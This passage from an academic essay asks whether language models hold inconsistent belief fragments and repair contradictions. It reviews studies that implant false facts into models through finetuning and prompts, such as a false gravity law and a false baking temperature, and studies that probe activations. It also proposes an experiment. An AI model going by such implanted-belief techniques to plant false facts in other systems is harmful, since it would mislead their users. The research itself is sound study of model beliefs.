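A model that fits the thesis of Inconsistency could give contradictory answers in two contexts, but would repair the contradiction if both answers became active together. Hu and colleagues showed that the first part is possible by editing a model to hold one new answer about a fact in Chinese and a different one in English. The edited model answered differently in each language. However, the researchers created the contradiction themselves, and no question required the model to compare the two answers. A single store with a different route from each language could behave in the same way.

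Slocum and colleagues describe a contradiction that they didn't deliberately train into the model. After they implanted the false law of gravity, the model used it to solve physics problems. But when they showed the model a text that stated this law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. As in the warehouse-fire experiment, the answer depended on the kind of question. A single store with different cues explains this fairly well, though asking what was wrong also implied that the text contained an error.

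Some answers contained both claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false baking temperature in Qwen3-32B and told it to think critically before answering. One of its answers described 350°F as common advice but still recommended 450°F. We would expect a repair within one context to look roughly like this, although this answer kept the false claim.

Models rarely changed their position while reasoning, and longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on how often they gave the false answer. If the original fact had survived in a separate fragment, longer reasoning should have given the model more chances to activate it. The result is easier to explain if training weakened the original fact in a single store, though the model may instead have kept searching the same fragment.

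### A prompt that contradicts a learned fact

To find out whether models repair contradictions within one context, researchers can put a false claim in the prompt and ask about it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed false claims about 3,462 facts in 19 ways each, which made 65,778 statements. For example, after a statement that London is the capital of France, they asked in separate prompts whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted a model as following the prompt only if it answered "no" about Paris and "yes" about London. If C is the number of such cases and M the number in which the model kept to the learned fact on both questions, their measure is

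C / (C + M).

The researchers tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and analysed the 16 that gave enough usable answers. Commands to remember the claim, appeals to authority and language people use with children were among the most persuasive wordings. Reports of what somebody believes and counterfactual statements were among the least persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models generally followed the prompt less often than smaller ones.

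None of this requires fragments. However a model stores information, "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is a weaker reason to answer "London" than the same claim attributed to a reference book. Larger models may also have learned the original facts more firmly.

Du and colleagues' measure leaves out the cases that matter most for the thesis of Inconsistency. When a model answers "yes" about both cities, it accepts two incompatible claims, but the case counts towards neither C nor M. Suppose that out of 100 cases, a model follows the prompt in 30, keeps to the learned fact in 30 and accepts both in 40. The measure is then 30/60, or 50 per cent, the same as if the model had never accepted both. To test for repair, researchers should report these double acceptances and ask both questions in the same prompt.

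Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, examined the model's activations as well as its answers. They put a false fact in a special section of the prompt and counted how often Qwen3-8B acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the original model did so only 9 per cent of the time. On other tasks, when it acted on the fact, it almost always cited the prompt.

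They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" registered in the activations. These words were much more prominent when the original model processed text that relied on a false fact in the prompt than when the prompt contained no fact. So the model could follow the claim in the prompt while still representing it as false. If the model was treating the claim as somebody else's, which would explain why it cited the source, then this isn't a failed repair.

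Slocum and colleagues' results with prompts are harder to interpret. Their prompted Llama model used the false claim in many tasks but often abandoned it when another model argued against it, even though their ordinary truth probe mostly classified the claim as true. They tested a much larger model than the other study did and chose the most effective of 20 long prompts, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Together, the studies suggest that we can't tell from a model's answer alone whether it has reconciled two claims or is only going along with one of them.

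### When the prompt is gone

Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that merging two belief fragments changes what a person has stored. A language model that resolves a contradiction in a prompt keeps the same weights, so it should give the same contradictory answers in a new conversation. Some systems could save a summary of the conversation and add it to later prompts. This would be more like Ana leaving a note about the pharmacy on her kitchen table than like merging two fragments, because the model would answer as before without the summary.

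Training can change how a model treats claims in its prompt without making any particular claim last. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a section of the prompt each time. They also included ordinary examples with no fact in the prompt, to keep the model's other answers unchanged. On new facts, the share of answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The model still gave up these facts more easily under challenge than facts trained into its weights. The trained model keeps a general tendency to rely on that section of the prompt, but a particular fact no longer influences its answers once the researchers remove it.

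Two contexts could merge permanently only if training brought them together. Howe and Wingate came close to testing this with paired passages. In most conditions, the passages didn't unify what a model had learned in different vocabularies. However, the paired passages agreed with each other, and Merge is supposed to start with a contradiction.

A better test would begin with a model that has learned from biographies that Ilse was born in Tarsk, and from questions that she was born somewhere else. Researchers would put both claims in one prompt, ask the model to decide between them, and then check in new conversations that it still gave a different town in each format. Next, they would train it on many transcripts in which it settled such conflicts. They would train a second copy of the model by the same amount on transcripts that quoted both formats but contained no conflicts.

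The researchers would then ask both copies where people work, using people who appeared in none of the transcripts and whose employers the model could previously give only in biographies. If resolving contradictions merges the two fragments, the first copy should answer these questions better than the second. If there is a single store and the transcripts only give practice in moving between formats, both copies should improve by about the same amount.
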